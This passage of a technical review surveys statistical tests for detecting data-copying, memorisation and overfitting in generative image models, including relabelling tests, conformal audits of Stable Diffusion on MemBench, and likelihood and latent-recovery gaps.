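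Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built such a model for the two crescents, which they call half-moons, with 2,000 training points. Some of its outputs repeated one of 20 chosen training points with very little noise, and the rest were new points with much more noise. For the versions with clusters, they ran the rank test in each cluster and kept the lowest result instead of averaging. The table gives the median p-value over ten runs.

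| Test | No copying | 10% copies | 20% copies | 30% copies | 40% copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test, all points together | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| Rank test, lowest of 5 clusters | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Rank test, lowest of 10 clusters | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | <0.001 |
| Rank test, lowest of 20 clusters | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | <0.001 |
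| Their own detector | 1.000 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Without clusters, the rank test did not detect copying at 10%, 20% or 30%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also count the result at 40% as a failure to detect copying, although its p-value of 0.026 is below the conventional limit of 0.05. Clusters help because some of them contain many copies and few poor outputs.

But choosing the lowest of many p-values makes chance results look significant. With 20 independent clusters and no copying, the lowest p-value would have a median of 0.034, almost exactly the 0.035 in the table. A standard correction multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of clusters. This raises the 0.005 at 30% to 0.1, so only the 40% case remains convincing.

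### Copying around a single training image

To avoid cancellation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues define copying separately for each training image. Let p(B) be the probability that a new real image falls in a region B, and q(B) the probability that an output does. An output is a (λ, γ)-copy of a training image x if there is a ball B centred on x (all images within some distance of x) such that

- the output lies in B,
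- q(B) ≥ λ · p(B), where λ is greater than 1, and
- p(B) ≤ γ.

For example, suppose one real image in 10,000 would fall within a certain distance of a training photograph, but one output in 100 does. The model gives the ball of that radius around the photograph 100 times its true probability, so with λ = 20 and γ = 1/4,000, the values used for the half-moons, every output in the ball counts as a copy. Without the limit γ, which keeps the balls small, a model that produced far too many cats could count as copying a single cat photograph.

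The copy rate is the share of outputs that are (λ, γ)-copies of any training image. It is 100% for a model that only repeats its training images and 0% for a perfect model. If 40% of outputs are exact copies and the rest are poor, the copy rate is 40%, because the poor outputs cannot offset the copies.

Their detector estimates the copy rate in three steps:

1. Generate a very large number of outputs. They used 200,000 for the half-moons.
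2. For each training image, find the largest ball that appears to satisfy the conditions on q(B) and p(B).
3. Generate a fresh set of outputs and count the share that fall in any of these balls.

p(B) is hard to estimate because the detector uses no held-out images, and a ball small enough to matter may contain no training image except the one at its centre. The detector therefore estimates the probability of a larger ball by counting the training images in it, then scales the result down. This requires that, at small scales, the probability of a ball is proportional to a fixed power k of its radius. Usually k is the number of independent ways in which the images can vary. For points in a plane k is 2, so a ball with a tenth of the radius has a hundredth of the probability. If k were 20, halving the radius would divide the probability by about a million, and getting k wrong by 1 would make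 the estimate wrong by a factor of two for every halving.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They prove that if the probability can change arbitrarily abruptly, then for any detector and any number of training images, there is a source for which that number is not enough.

Their experiment covers only points in a plane. To get p-values, they ran the detector 1,000 times on a perfect model, drawing fresh points from the true distribution each time, which is easy for half-moons but not for photographs.

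The definition can also produce false alarms, because it does not compare training images with held-out ones. For example, a model might learn nothing from any particular image but produce the same realistic picture every time. With 2,000 training images and γ = 1/4,000, an average of 0.5 training images would be close enough for the picture to count as a copy. The chance that at least one is that close is about 39%. If one is, the copy rate would be 100%.

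It also misses copies that the model has altered consistently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model that made black-and-white copies of its colour training photographs would go undetected. Such copies may be far from the originals in pixel distance and so lie outside all the small balls. Measuring distances between SSCD embeddings might help, but the smoothness assumption would then have to hold for the embeddings.

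### Authenticity: a check on single outputs

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, propose a test that classifies each output and needs no held-out images. It finds the training image nearest to the output, then measures how far that training image is from its own nearest neighbour in the training set. If the output is closer to the training image than that neighbour is, the output is classed as unauthentic. A model's authenticity is the share of its outputs that pass the test.

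Researchers can use the authenticity score to discard suspicious outputs before publishing a synthetic dataset. Alaa and colleagues re-examined a contest to produce synthetic intensive-care records. The winning entry had only added noise to real patients' data, and by their measure it was one of the least authentic. Researchers still use the score for synthetic tables, as in *TVineSynth* (2025).

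The rule is very strict, though. Suppose two training images lie at 0 and 10 on a line and are each other's nearest neighbours. Any output between them, even one exactly halfway, is unauthentic, because it is at most 5 from the nearer image and the two images are 10 apart. A low authenticity score therefore means little without knowing how new, real images score.

### Do these scores respond to memorisation?

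Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, first tested these scores on an artificial case, using a VAE that builds a portrait from many layers of codes. They took the codes for the first few layers from a training portrait and let the model choose the rest at random. The more layers they took from the portrait, the more closely the output reproduced it. As the number of layers increased, C_T changed from positive to negative and authenticity fell from nearly 100% to 20%, as both scores should when outputs get closer to copies. A third score, which compares how well a model's outputs account for the training images and for the test images, hardly changed.

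In this experiment, every output became a closer reproduction at the same time, whereas real models copy only some of their training images. Stein and colleagues therefore next tested 13 models trained on CIFAR-10. They searched 100,000 outputs from each and found exact copies from most of the models, using a relative pixel distance based on that of Carlini and colleagues. Yet with DINOv2 embeddings (a successor to DINO), C_T was between 43 and 69 for all 13, which would indicate severe underfitting. Authenticity was between 77% and 94% for the models but only 72% for CIFAR-10's own test photographs, so models that copied scored as more original than new photographs.

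They then replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have memorised, apart from a few near-duplicates. C_T and authenticity hardly changed, so they must depend mainly on something other than memorisation. An experiment with points in a plane suggests what it is. They drew 1,000 training points from five overlapping clusters and scored several artificial models:

| Model | Authenticity | C_T | Modified C_T |
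|---|---|---|---|
| New points from the true source | 41.2% | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Only the centres of the five clusters | 20.0% | −16.14 | −0.86 |
| Random training points | 0.0% | −25.26 | −16.71 |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 77.3% | 18.42 | 1.37 |

The perfect model in the first row has an authenticity of only 41.2%, so the rule wrongly rejects more than half of its outputs. The worst model, in the last row, has the highest authenticity because its outputs are far from everything. C_T is correct for the perfect model but strongly negative for the model that repeats the cluster centres, although that model never used the training points. Training points are densest around the centres, so an output there has a near neighbour even if the model has memorised nothing.

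Stein and colleagues got a similar result with photographs. They ran an ImageNet diffusion model with a guidance scale of 4 instead of 1.5, which made its images more realistic but much less varied within each class. At the higher scale, C_T was −43, although they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying by any ImageNet model.

The modified C_T in the table reverses the direction of the search. It measures the distance from each training and held-out image to the nearest generated image, then tests whether the training images are closer. Both kinds of real image are compared with the same outputs, so a lack of variety in those outputs affects them equally, and the score for the cluster centres falls to −0.86. Another option is to keep the original score and find its error rate by randomly relabelling training and held-out images.

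Even the modified score did not match the amount of copying in the CIFAR-10 models well. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with the relative pixel distance. But they had to adjust its settings by hand for each collection, and they advise against using the resulting share of copies to rank models.

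## Tests with a known error rate, for whole models and for single images

A model can score as a copier even if its developers built it without the training set. Majhi and Bagchi show this with artificial images, each a list of ten numbers drawn from the standard bell curve. They drew 200 as a training set T and another 200 as a held-out set H. Their model, which had no access to either set, drew 500 outputs from a bell curve with the same centre but 0.7 times the width. Its Z_U was −9.8, and Meehan and colleagues treat values far below 0 as data-copying.

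The cause is the same as for the model that repeated cluster centres. Outputs near the middle are close to real images in general, including the training images. On average, held-out images were 2.14 from their nearest training image, and outputs were 1.77 from theirs. The table compares this model with three others. The table's last column comes from a different test, described below.

| Model | Average distance from outputs to nearest training image | Z_U | p-value by relabelling |
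|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as wide, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Correct width, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 times as wide, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Correct width, one fifth copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

Z_U suggests more copying in the narrow model than in the model that really copies. Using more samples does not fix this. Majhi and Bagchi prove that if Δ is below 1/2, Z_U falls without limit as the numbers of generated and held-out images grow, even for a model built without T.

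Z_U is a valid test of its null hypothesis, Δ = 1/2, but a model can violate that hypothesis just by producing unusually typical images. Researchers still take a negative score as evidence of memorisation. Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do so for generators of 3D shapes in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, although they compare only models whose outputs are of similar quality. An image generator they trained for comparison had a Z_U of +8.58 with DINOv2 embeddings and −8.71 with SSCD embeddings, so even the sign depended on the embedding.

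### Relabelling the real images

The remedy is the reshuffling test described earlier, which compares the real split between T and H with random splits of the same images. The p-value is the share of splits, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real split.

For the models in the table, the score was the nearest-neighbour fraction, the share of outputs whose nearest real image is in T. The narrow model's outputs are as close to H as to T, so the score for the real split is not unusual and the p-value is 0.91.

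The test is exact if the developers chose at random which images of one pool to train on and which to hold out as H. If the outputs do not depend on that choice, then, given the outputs and the pool, every way of dividing the pool is equally likely. Statisticians call the images exchangeable, because swapping the labels "training" and "held-out" would not change the probabilities. The real split is then equivalent to one more random split. With 199 reshuffles, a p-value of 0.05 or less requires the real score to be among the top 10 of 200, which happens at most 5% of the time.

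This argument works for any score and any number of images, and it does not rely on the bell curve. Any other quantity in the calculation, such as a distance threshold, must come from the pooled images without using their labels.

Relabelling also accounts for differences in set size. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) warns that when 80% of the data is used for training and 20% is held out, outputs tend to be nearer to a training example even if the model generalises well. The reshuffled sets have the same unequal sizes, so their scores contain the same bias.

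### Which scores indicate copying

A low p-value shows that the outputs depend on which images were in the training set. Whether it also indicates copying depends on the score. Majhi and Bagchi compared several scores on 29 small generators trained on CIFAR-10. Four were diffusion models that copied training images in at least a fifth of their outputs. Another 24 copied almost nothing. Of these, 11 were diffusion models that made at most six copies in 500 outputs, and the rest were the 13 VAEs and GANs, which made none. Majhi and Bagchi set aside the remaining model as borderline.

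| Score | Source of the p-value | Copying models detected (of 4) | Other models flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_U | Bell curve | 4 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction | Relabelling | 4 | 7 |
| Z_U | Relabelling | 4 | 5 |
| C_T (Z_U averaged over cells) | Relabelling | 4 | 4 |
| Count of near-duplicates | Relabelling | 4 | 0 |
| Small-scale overlap | Relabelling | 4 | 1 |

For models trained on only some of CIFAR-10's training images, these results use a random split. The standard test images gave slightly different counts.

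The bell curve fails because it is valid only if Z_U averages 0 without copying. When Majhi and Bagchi reshuffled the labels, the average was −10.8 for the diffusion models trained on 200 images and +14.8 for one of the GANs. In pixel space, the diffusion models' outputs were closer to every real image than real images are to each other, and the GAN's outputs were farther away.

Chance does not explain why the nearest-neighbour fraction flagged seven models. With 24 tests at the 5% level, we would expect only about one rejection by chance, and Majhi and Bagchi accept that these models' outputs depend on their training images. The clearest case is a GAN trained on 50 images. It had overfitted, since about 84% of its outputs were nearer to one of those images than to any held-out image, but none of the outputs was a copy.

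The count of near-duplicates does not measure this leaning. It is the number of outputs within a distance r₀ of a training image, minus the number within r₀ of a held-out image, where r₀ is a quarter of the typical gap between neighbouring real images. If an output moves from a full gap away from a training image to 0.9 of a gap, that image may become its nearest neighbour, but the output is still too far away to be counted. The two scores disagreed on seven models, and only the nearest-neighbour fraction flagged them. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016.

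Part of this success comes from how Majhi and Bagchi label the models. They use the same distance r₀ to decide which models copy, so a score based on r₀ is bound to agree well with their labels. The comparison shows that the count distinguishes overfitting from close copying, but it doesn't test whether the count detects looser copies, such as a cropped photograph or a room with a different carpet.

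### How many copies the test needs

To measure sensitivity, Majhi and Bagchi took a model that had been trained on 5,000 images and copied none of them, then replaced some of its 500 outputs with slightly noisy copies of training images. They ran five trials at each of two noise levels. With 10 copies, or 2% of the outputs, both the count and the overlap score detected the copying in all ten trials. With five copies, the count detected it in seven trials and the overlap score in eight. The nearest-neighbour fraction and Z_U needed 50 copies to do as well, because they include all the outputs. Most outputs carry no information about copying, and their random variation hides the effect of a few copies.

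Real copies can be harder to detect than artificial ones. For the borderline model, which made 24 copies, the overlap score gave a p-value of 0.055 with the standard test images as the held-out set and 0.02 with a random split. The overlap score gives less weight to copies near the edge of r₀, so these copies may have been harder to detect because they were less exact than the artificial ones.

The same score reflects the decline in copying as the training set grows. The models trained on 100, 200 and 500 images reproduced 96, 128 and 74 different training images, and each had the lowest possible p-value, 0.005. Copying had almost stopped in the two runs with 1,000 images, and their p-values were 0.13 and 0.68. Three models trained on 2,000, 5,000 and 50,000 images made no copies, and their p-values were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.66. All these p-values use the standard test images as the held-out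 set. With a random split instead, the p-value for the 5,000-image model was 0.02, which makes it the one model that the overlap score flags in the table above.

### The overlap score

Majhi and Bagchi recommend the overlap score, which comes from topology, the mathematics of how shapes connect. The method places a ball of radius r around every generated image and every training image. When r is small, the two sets of balls overlap only where a generated image is very close to a training image, and each reproduced training image gives one separate region of overlap. The method counts these regions, with a correction for holes, and subtracts the count for the held-out images. It then adds up the differences over all radii from 0 to r₀.

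The overlap score counts distinct images, whereas a count of copies can be large because a model repeats a few images many times. One model trained on 200 images made 401 copies of 128 images, and the number of extra regions was 116. The overlap score also depends less on the choice of r₀. When Majhi and Bagchi varied r₀ for six generators with borderline results, the near-duplicate count changed its verdict for three and the overlap score for two. At the smallest r₀, the near-duplicate count missed the copying by the model trained on 500 images, but the overlap score detected it at every setting.

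An extension of the method tests whether two models copy the same images. Two models trained from different random starts on the same 200 images had 109 copied images in common, compared with 83 expected by chance.

The computation needed to find the regions grows quickly with the length of the lists, so each picture has to be reduced to five numbers first. This reduction makes the number of regions unreliable when few copies are exact. For Stable Diffusion, the number of regions kept rising as Majhi and Bagchi added outputs, though the number of images copied at the pixel level hardly changed. They acknowledge that the simple count avoids false alarms at least as well.

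### Why Stable Diffusion needs a different test

Nobody set aside a random part of Stable Diffusion's training data before training. Majhi and Bagchi therefore let T be 61 images the model is known to have memorised, and H be training images it had not memorised. Outputs from prompts that trigger the memorised images gave low p-values every time. But Z_U, even with relabelling, also gave low p-values for outputs from ordinary captions, although those outputs reproduced none of the 61 images. The two sets of real images must therefore differ in some other way, so the test is no longer exact.

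The same difficulty affects attempts to prove that a company trained on someone's data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that such a proof requires a low false alarm rate, and that establishing this rate requires knowing how the model would behave if the data had not been in its training set. Nobody can find this out for a large finished model, because it can't be retrained without the data.

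For single images, Majhi and Bagchi instead compare each suspected image with control images, which the model has not memorised and which go through the same generation procedure. They took the suspected images from *MemBench*, a benchmark for methods that try to prevent copying. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) built it without LAION, which was no longer available. Their program changes a prompt one word at a time, favouring words that increase the prompt-dependent part of the noise prediction, the signal that Wen and colleagues use. It then generates 100 pictures from each promising prompt and looks for groups of at least 20 similar ones. A reverse image search finds possible originals on the web, and a person checks the match.

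This produced 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, which trigger 151 memorised images. Majhi and Bagchi could still download 61 of the images, with 1,826 prompts between them. They scored each image by the median SSCD similarity between it and the pictures generated from its prompts. For the controls, they generated 12 pictures from each of 300 captions of heavily duplicated LAION images and compared them with the caption's own image. If N controls are available,

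p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected image) / (N + 1)

This is a conformal p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study it in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* as a way to decide whether a new observation differs from a reference set. It is valid if an unmemorised image's score is exchangeable with the controls' scores. An image that scores higher than all 300 controls gets a p-value of 1/301, or 0.0033.

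### Testing many images at once

If each of the 61 images is tested at a limit of 0.05, about three would be flagged as memorised by chance even if the model had memorised none of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of such errors among the images it selects, at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 · k / 61, and selects the first k images. All the p-values depend on the same controls, so they are not independent, but Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds.

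Majhi and Bagchi selected 36 of the 61 images in this way, and say the audit "certifies" them. The guarantee covers the group, so it does not mean that each image has a 95% chance of being memorised. A variant by the statistician Storey first estimates the share of candidates that are unmemorised, then relaxes the limit accordingly. It estimated 29% and certified 44 images.

The number of controls matters because it determines the lowest possible p-value. With 61 controls, that is 1/62, or 0.016, and the procedure cannot certify anything unless at least 20 images reach it. Here 32 images did, and the procedure certified them all. Using 300 controls added four more. The number of pictures per caption matters less. With one picture per caption, the audit certified about 31 images on average, and with two it certified 37. Using more than two made no improvement on this benchmark.

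As a check, Majhi and Bagchi treated 61 of the 300 controls as suspects and used the other 239 as the reference set. They repeated this with 20,000 random choices of the 61, and the audit certified at least one of them in only 0.01% of the runs. The check is less demanding than it sounds, because with 239 controls the procedure certifies nothing unless at least six suspects beat every control.

### Two ways to choose the wrong controls

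Ranking a suspected image against random images by their similarity to the pictures generated from its caption is not a reliable alternative. The caption describes the suspected image, so that image can rank higher than the others even if the model has not copied it. For example, a prompt for a red barn in snow produces a red barn in snow, which resembles the original photograph more than it resembles a random picture of a shoe.

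Majhi and Bagchi tried this design on 2,365 images that the model had not memorised, and it made 596 discoveries, all of them false. About 38% of the p-values were below 0.05, when a valid test would give at most 5%. Their matched controls avoid this by comparing each control image with pictures generated from its own caption, so the tested images and the controls both benefit from a matching description.

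The other mistake is to underestimate how much the controls vary. To build a control for an image with 21 generated pictures, one could draw 21 similarity scores at random from a pool with one score per control caption, and take their median. This avoids generating many pictures from every caption, but it hides the differences between captions. Suppose half the captions typically give a similarity of 0.02 and half give 0.14. The median score of 21 pictures from one caption would then be near 0.02 or 0.14, depending on the caption. A random draw of 21 scores mixes the two kinds, so its median reflects the mixture instead of any one caption.

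In the experiment, the standard deviation of the medians was 0.016 with mixed captions and 0.050 when all the pictures came from the same caption. The mixed-caption reference set was therefore about three times too narrow, which made ordinary scores look extreme and raised the number of certified images from 36 to 47. Some of the additional images may be memorised, but the 5% limit does not apply to them.

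### Typical and occasional copying

The median similarity measures what a prompt usually produces. If a model reproduces an image in 7% of attempts, the median of 12 pictures will almost never reveal it. The maximum can reveal it, provided that the controls have as many attempts. Majhi and Bagchi limited each image and each control to 12 pictures, then ranked each image's maximum against the controls' maximums. This certified about 46 of the 61 images, compared with 35 for the median under the same limit.

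The usual rule, which counts an image as copied if any output has an SSCD similarity above 0.5, flagged 39 images. The median audit certified 30 of these, plus six that the rule missed. The calibrated maximum confirmed about seven of the nine flagged images that the audit did not certify. The rule is reasonably accurate here, but its rate of false flags rises with the number of attempts. Only one of 2,365 control pictures scored above 0.5. If attempts were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 1% of images after 21 attempts and 6% after 138, the largest number for any image in the benchmark.

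Neither the median nor the maximum helps if outputs are compared with the wrong training image. For Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi matched known trigger prompts to training images by caption and compared the outputs with those images, but the audit certified none of them. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs had a similarity above 0.5 to some image in the collection, which consisted mostly of flooring advertisements. These were template copies of the kind Webster described. The model reproduced the room, but the image matched by caption showed it with a different floor. When they compared each output with all the candidates, 189 of 197 prompts passed. However, the controls were general captions instead of flooring captions, so the 5% limit does not strictly apply.

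### Scoring methods that prevent copying

Hong and colleagues created MemBench to compare methods that prevent copying during generation. Two of these insert random words or numbers into the prompt. Wen and colleagues' method adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the prompt has little influence on the noise prediction. A fourth method shifts the network's attention away from the words that trigger the copy. Majhi and Bagchi applied each method to the suspected images and the controls, then repeated their audit with the median.

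| Method | Images certified (of 61) | Images with any output above 0.5 | Outputs above 0.5 (of 1,811) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 |
| Random words | 11 | 22 | 171 |
| Random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Adjusted prompt | 0 | 21 | 73 |
| Adjusted prompt, stronger | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Shifted attention | 6 | 17 | 114 |

By the usual rule, most of the methods roughly halve the number of copied images. The methods look better under the audit, where between two thirds and all of the certified images no longer pass. Failing to pass does not prove improvement, so Majhi and Bagchi also checked the similarities directly and found that they fell for all 36 images under every method, while the controls' similarities changed by less than 0.01.

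But 0 certified images does not mean that copying has stopped. With the weaker form of prompt adjustment, 4% of outputs still scored above 0.5, involving 21 different images. The result under the usual rule barely changes when the model copies an image less often, because one copy among many attempts is enough. The median can miss copying that occurs in fewer than half of the attempts. The last column shows the change more clearly than either, with falls of between 60% and 95%, but it has no error rate.

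Hong and colleagues found that all four of these methods also made the pictures match their prompts less well, which neither test measures. Prompt adjustment did best and did no harm to ordinary prompts, but at the setting that nearly eliminated copies, the pictures were only loosely related to the trigger prompts.

Kriplani and colleagues found random words and numbers less effective. They added a grey border of random brightness to each training image, then gave the model the image without its border and had it fill the border in. The brightness is unrelated to the picture, so a model that has not memorised the border can get it right only by chance, at a rate known in advance. Changing the prompt made no meaningful difference to the number of correct borders. They suggest that the image itself triggers recall of the border, whatever the prompt.

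However, luck may explain most of the correct borders. In a related experiment on 5,000 training images, Kriplani and colleagues counted 1,085 borders within 0.1 of the right brightness, 557 within 0.05 and 68 within 0.005. If they tested all 5,000 images and every brightness from 0 to 1 was equally likely, always guessing mid-grey would give about 1,000, 500 and 50. If luck does explain most of them, a method could prevent much of the real memorisation and hardly change the totals.

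### Limits of the guarantees

The single-image audit requires the original images and a list of suspects, so it gives only a lower limit on how much a model has memorised. Majhi and Bagchi point out that their evidence comes from one benchmark of 61 images and three related models, two of which inherited weights from the first. The controls must also be comparable to the suspected images. Each control had 12 pictures in the main audit, while the suspected images had a median of 21. Limiting both to 12 hardly changed the result, but this does not prove that the scores are exchangeable.

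Even with suitable controls, the false-discovery limit holds only on average over the possible sets of controls. An auditor has just one set, which may contain unusually low scores. Bates and colleagues give a formula for the resulting variation. With 300 controls, a fixed cut-off of 8/301 should wrongly flag 2.7% of unmemorised images on average, but the true rate varies between sets of controls with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. They also give adjusted p-values that are valid for most sets of controls, but these detect fewer cases.

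In any one list of selected images, the share of errors can also differ from the average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly control the average, and develops limits on the share itself. Such a limit would suit an auditor who has to defend a particular list.

Majhi and Bagchi published their work in October 2026, and by early December nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated their experiments. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used conformal calibration for a different purpose that same month, in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They check for memorisation at each of the 18 steps a CIFAR-10 model takes to generate a picture, so that generation can stop before the copy is complete. Eighteen checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, could raise a false alarm for up to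 60% of harmless pictures if they were independent. To avoid this, the group takes a picture's highest score over all the steps and compares it with the highest scores of 383 pictures known to be harmless.

With a target false alarm rate of 5%, the measured rates were 4.4% and 5.0% for two signals, and both signals detected more than 99% of copies. But Jing and colleagues counted only pictures with an SSCD similarity above 0.9 as copies and only those below 0.5 as harmless. They left out the pictures in between, which are the hardest to judge, so the error rates do not cover them.

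## Overfitting: does the model treat training images differently from held-out ones

Tests on generated images can only detect copying that appears in those images. Other checks measure how well the model handles individual real images. If it handles training images better than comparable held-out ones, it has overfitted, whether or not it reproduces any of them.

### The gap in loss or likelihood

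For a diffusion model, the natural measure is the loss that training reduces, averaged over many draws of the noise ε added to an image x:

L(x) = average of ‖(guessed noise) − ε‖²

The gap compares the two sets of real images:

gap = (mean of L(x) over H) − (mean of L(x) over T)

A gap clearly above zero indicates overfitting. In the earlier example, the training set is two numbers, −1 and +1. If 0.3 is a held-out "image" from the same population and there is little noise (s = 0.99), the exact denoiser predicts +1 whether the noisy input came from +1 or from 0.3. The squared error of its clean prediction is about 0 for the training image and 0.49 for the held-out one. The straight-line denoiser has an error of about 0.01 for both, so it has no gap.

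A VAE allows the same comparison with likelihoods. The likelihood p(x) is the probability density that the model gives to image x, and it is high if the model often generates images very close to x. Here the gap is the mean of log p(x) over T minus its mean over H. Computing p(x) exactly would require adding up the contributions of all possible codes, so researchers estimate it from a sample of codes.

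A GAN's generator takes random numbers as input, not images, so it has no loss for a given photograph. It has no usable density either, because a few hundred random numbers cannot produce every possible picture, and almost every real photograph, even one from the training set, differs at least slightly from everything the generator can produce. The discriminator does accept photographs, but its scores reflect what it has learned, and the generator may not have learned the same things.

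Even where the loss is available, averaging it over all noise levels can hide a gap. Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, studied flow matching, a relative of diffusion used in newer image generators. The network receives the mixture (1 − λ) · noise + λ · image and predicts the difference between the image and the noise. At each of eleven values of λ, they compared the average reconstruction errors E for training and held-out examples:

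Δ(λ) = (E_H − E_T) / (E_H + E_T)

The gap between errors on held-out and training data was small near pure noise and near the clean image, and largest in between. Most of the experiments used music, but a model trained on photographs of faces showed the same pattern. For the main model, trained on piano recordings, the gap peaked at 0.09, meaning errors were about 20% higher on held-out recordings than on training ones. The peak rose from 0.06 to 0.12 as the model grew from 140 million to 880 million weights.

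The gap began to grow early in training, while the held-out loss was still falling. A model can learn general patterns, which lower the held-out loss, while also learning details that help only with the training examples. A falling held-out loss therefore doesn't rule out overfitting, although developers usually take it as a sign that a model is not overfitting. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds that outputs start to depend on the particular training sample before the held-out loss rises.

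### Searching for the input that rebuilds an image

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, found a way to run this kind of check on a GAN. For a real image y, they search for the input z that makes the generator G produce the closest possible picture. They start from random numbers and adjust them step by step to reduce ‖G(z) − y‖². The median recovery error of a set of images Y is

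MRE(Y) = median over y in Y of min_z ‖G(z) − y‖²

and the gap between held-out and training images is

MRE-gap = (MRE(H) − MRE(T)) / MRE(H)

If the median error is 0.030 for training images and 0.040 for held-out ones, the MRE-gap is 25%. The search covers everything the generator can produce, so it can find a memorised photograph that would rarely or never turn up in a random sample.

They applied the method to CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, using three GANs and two generators trained to rebuild images. The first of these two generators, GLO, assigns a random code to each training image and learns to turn that code into the image. The second, AEGAN, is an autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator added. Its encoder supplies the code, so no search is needed. The table shows the MRE-gap by number of training images.

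| Generator | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 97.0% | 75.9% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| AEGAN | 90.2% | 26.8% | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| DCGAN | – | – | – | 1.8% |
| MESCH (a GAN) | – | – | – | 0.7% |
| PGGAN | – | – | – | 2.2% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distributions of errors by measuring the largest difference between the shares of training and held-out images that fall below the same error. With 8,192 training images, the differences for GLO and AEGAN were far too large to be due to chance. With 26,000, none of the five generators showed a detectable difference.

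Webster and colleagues concluded that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs. But they could not train good GANs on small collections, so they tested only GANs trained on collections large enough that the other generators showed no detectable gap between training and held-out images either. GANs can overfit, as the one that Majhi and Bagchi trained on 50 images did.

The median can also hide memorisation of a few images. If a generator rebuilt 5% of its training images perfectly and the rest only as well as held-out images, the median training error would only fall from the 50th percentile of held-out errors to the 47th.

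A search can also get stuck before it finds the best input. For MESCH, a single search found a plausible match for 68% of training images and 67% of held-out ones. With ten starting points, the figures rose to 98% and 99%. Running the search on the generator's own outputs is a useful control, because an input that reproduces them exactly must exist. A PGGAN trained on bedroom images failed this control on every image, so Webster and colleagues left it out. In a latent diffusion model, a low recovery error may also come from the decoder, which may have learned from other images.

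### Leaving one image out

To find out which images a model has memorised, van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, proposed a score for each training image xᵢ:

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ)

Here D is the training set, and P is the likelihood of the image averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 0 means the image is equally likely whether or not it is in the training set. A score of 10 means that including the image makes it e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely.

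Retraining a model for every image would take too long, so the training set was split into ten parts and ten VAEs were trained, each with a different part left out. Repeating this for ten random splits gave 100 models. Each image was used to train 90 of them and held out from the other 10, and the score compares these two groups.

In one experiment on handwritten digits, the average training and held-out losses showed no visible gap, but training on one particular image raised its log likelihood by about 80, from −178 in models that had not trained on it to −97 in models that had. A log likelihood of −97 was about average for images of that digit. The average losses didn't show this change because they were taken over tens of thousands of images, so even a large effect on one image barely altered them.

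Memorised images do not have to be outliers. Van den Burg and Williams examined the 5% of images in a celebrity face dataset with the highest memorisation scores, which measure how much the model relies on each image. More than half had likelihoods in the range that covers the middle 90% of images, so likelihood alone could not have identified them. The scores were also not strongly related to how close the model's outputs came to each image, which is what a nearest-neighbour test measures.

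This score misses memorisation of duplicated images. If the training set contains a photograph twice, removing one copy leaves the other, so the likelihood hardly changes and the score stays near 0. Yet duplicated photographs are the ones that models copy most readily. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately exclude this kind of memorisation. The score also describes a training procedure, not one finished model, so an outsider who cannot retrain the model cannot calculate it.

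### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, estimate likelihoods from a model's outputs, so their method works for GANs too. It has four steps:

1. Compute embeddings of the generated, training and held-out images.
2. Centre a bell curve on each generated image's embedding gⱼ, and use the average of the m curves as the model's density: p(x) = (1/m) · Σⱼ N(x; gⱼ, σⱼ²).
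3. Choose the width σⱼ of each curve so that the training images become as likely as possible.
4. Measure how likely the held-out images are under the result.

The score is

FLD = −(100/d) · (mean of log p(x) over H) − C

where d is the length of the embedding and C is a constant that sets the score of an ideal generator to 0. Lower is better.

The third step penalises copying. If an output is almost identical to a training image, the best width for its curve is close to 0, because a narrow curve gives that training image a very high density. But a narrow curve adds nothing to the density of the held-out images, so the score gets worse. Blurred outputs and missing kinds of image also worsen the score, so a poor FLD alone is not evidence of overfitting. To detect overfitting, Jiralerspong and colleagues compute the score with T in place of H and subtract the ordinary score. A negative difference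 means the training images are more likely than the held-out ones.

One test gradually replaced a model's outputs with altered copies of CIFAR-10 training images. The FLD gap detected the copying for every type of alteration tested, but C_T missed it for the largest alterations.

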